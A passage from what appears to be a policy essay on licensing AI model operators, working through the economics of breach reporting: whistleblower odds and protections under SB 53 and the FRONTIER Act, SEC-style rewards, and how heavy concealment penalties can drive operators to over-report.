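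Employees are the other main source of exposure. If ten people know about a hidden breach, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

At that level, the penalty needed in the example falls from $200 million to about $75 million. Real employees influence one another, so the chance is probably lower when a manager has told them all to keep quiet. Still, protecting them costs the government far less than collecting large fines.

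Existing whistleblower protection is uneven. Federal law bars nuclear companies from retaliating against workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who work on managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but would not cover a technician at a company that only hosts the model. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including such a technician, report an incident confidentially, but it would not require officials to review reports from anyone except developers.

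A license could go further by protecting everyone who works at the site, including contractors, and by voiding any agreement that stops them from contacting the authority. It could also offer a reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, or $20 million to $60 million on a $200 million penalty. That much money might tempt an employee who discovers a breach to wait until the company has missed its deadline. The authority could refuse to pay anyone who had a chance to report the breach in time and didn't.

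### When operators report everything

Strong penalties can produce too many reports. Suppose the concealment penalty is $300 million and the other figures stay the same. Hiding a real breach then costs an expected 0.2 × ($50 million + $300 million) = $70 million, which is $20 million more than reporting it. If a report on a harmless event costs $20,000 in staff time, the operator gains by filing one whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.1 percent. In the earlier example, 1 percent of the 1,000 suspicious events were real breaches, so the operators would report all 1,000.

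Laube and Böhme leave over-reporting out of their model, but they note that it has occurred under other notification laws and can reduce the quality of the information. An operator could also over-report deliberately, to hide a serious breach among a hundred trivial ones.

The authority can reduce the problem by not punishing honest mistakes. If an analyst examines an alert, decides that it doesn't meet the license's criteria and writes down why, the operator should face no penalty if she turns out to be wrong. She then has no reason to report the event just to be safe. Inspectors can read her note later and judge whether she believed it. To misuse this rule, an operator would have to falsify a record and hope that nobody else who saw the alert ever contradicted it.
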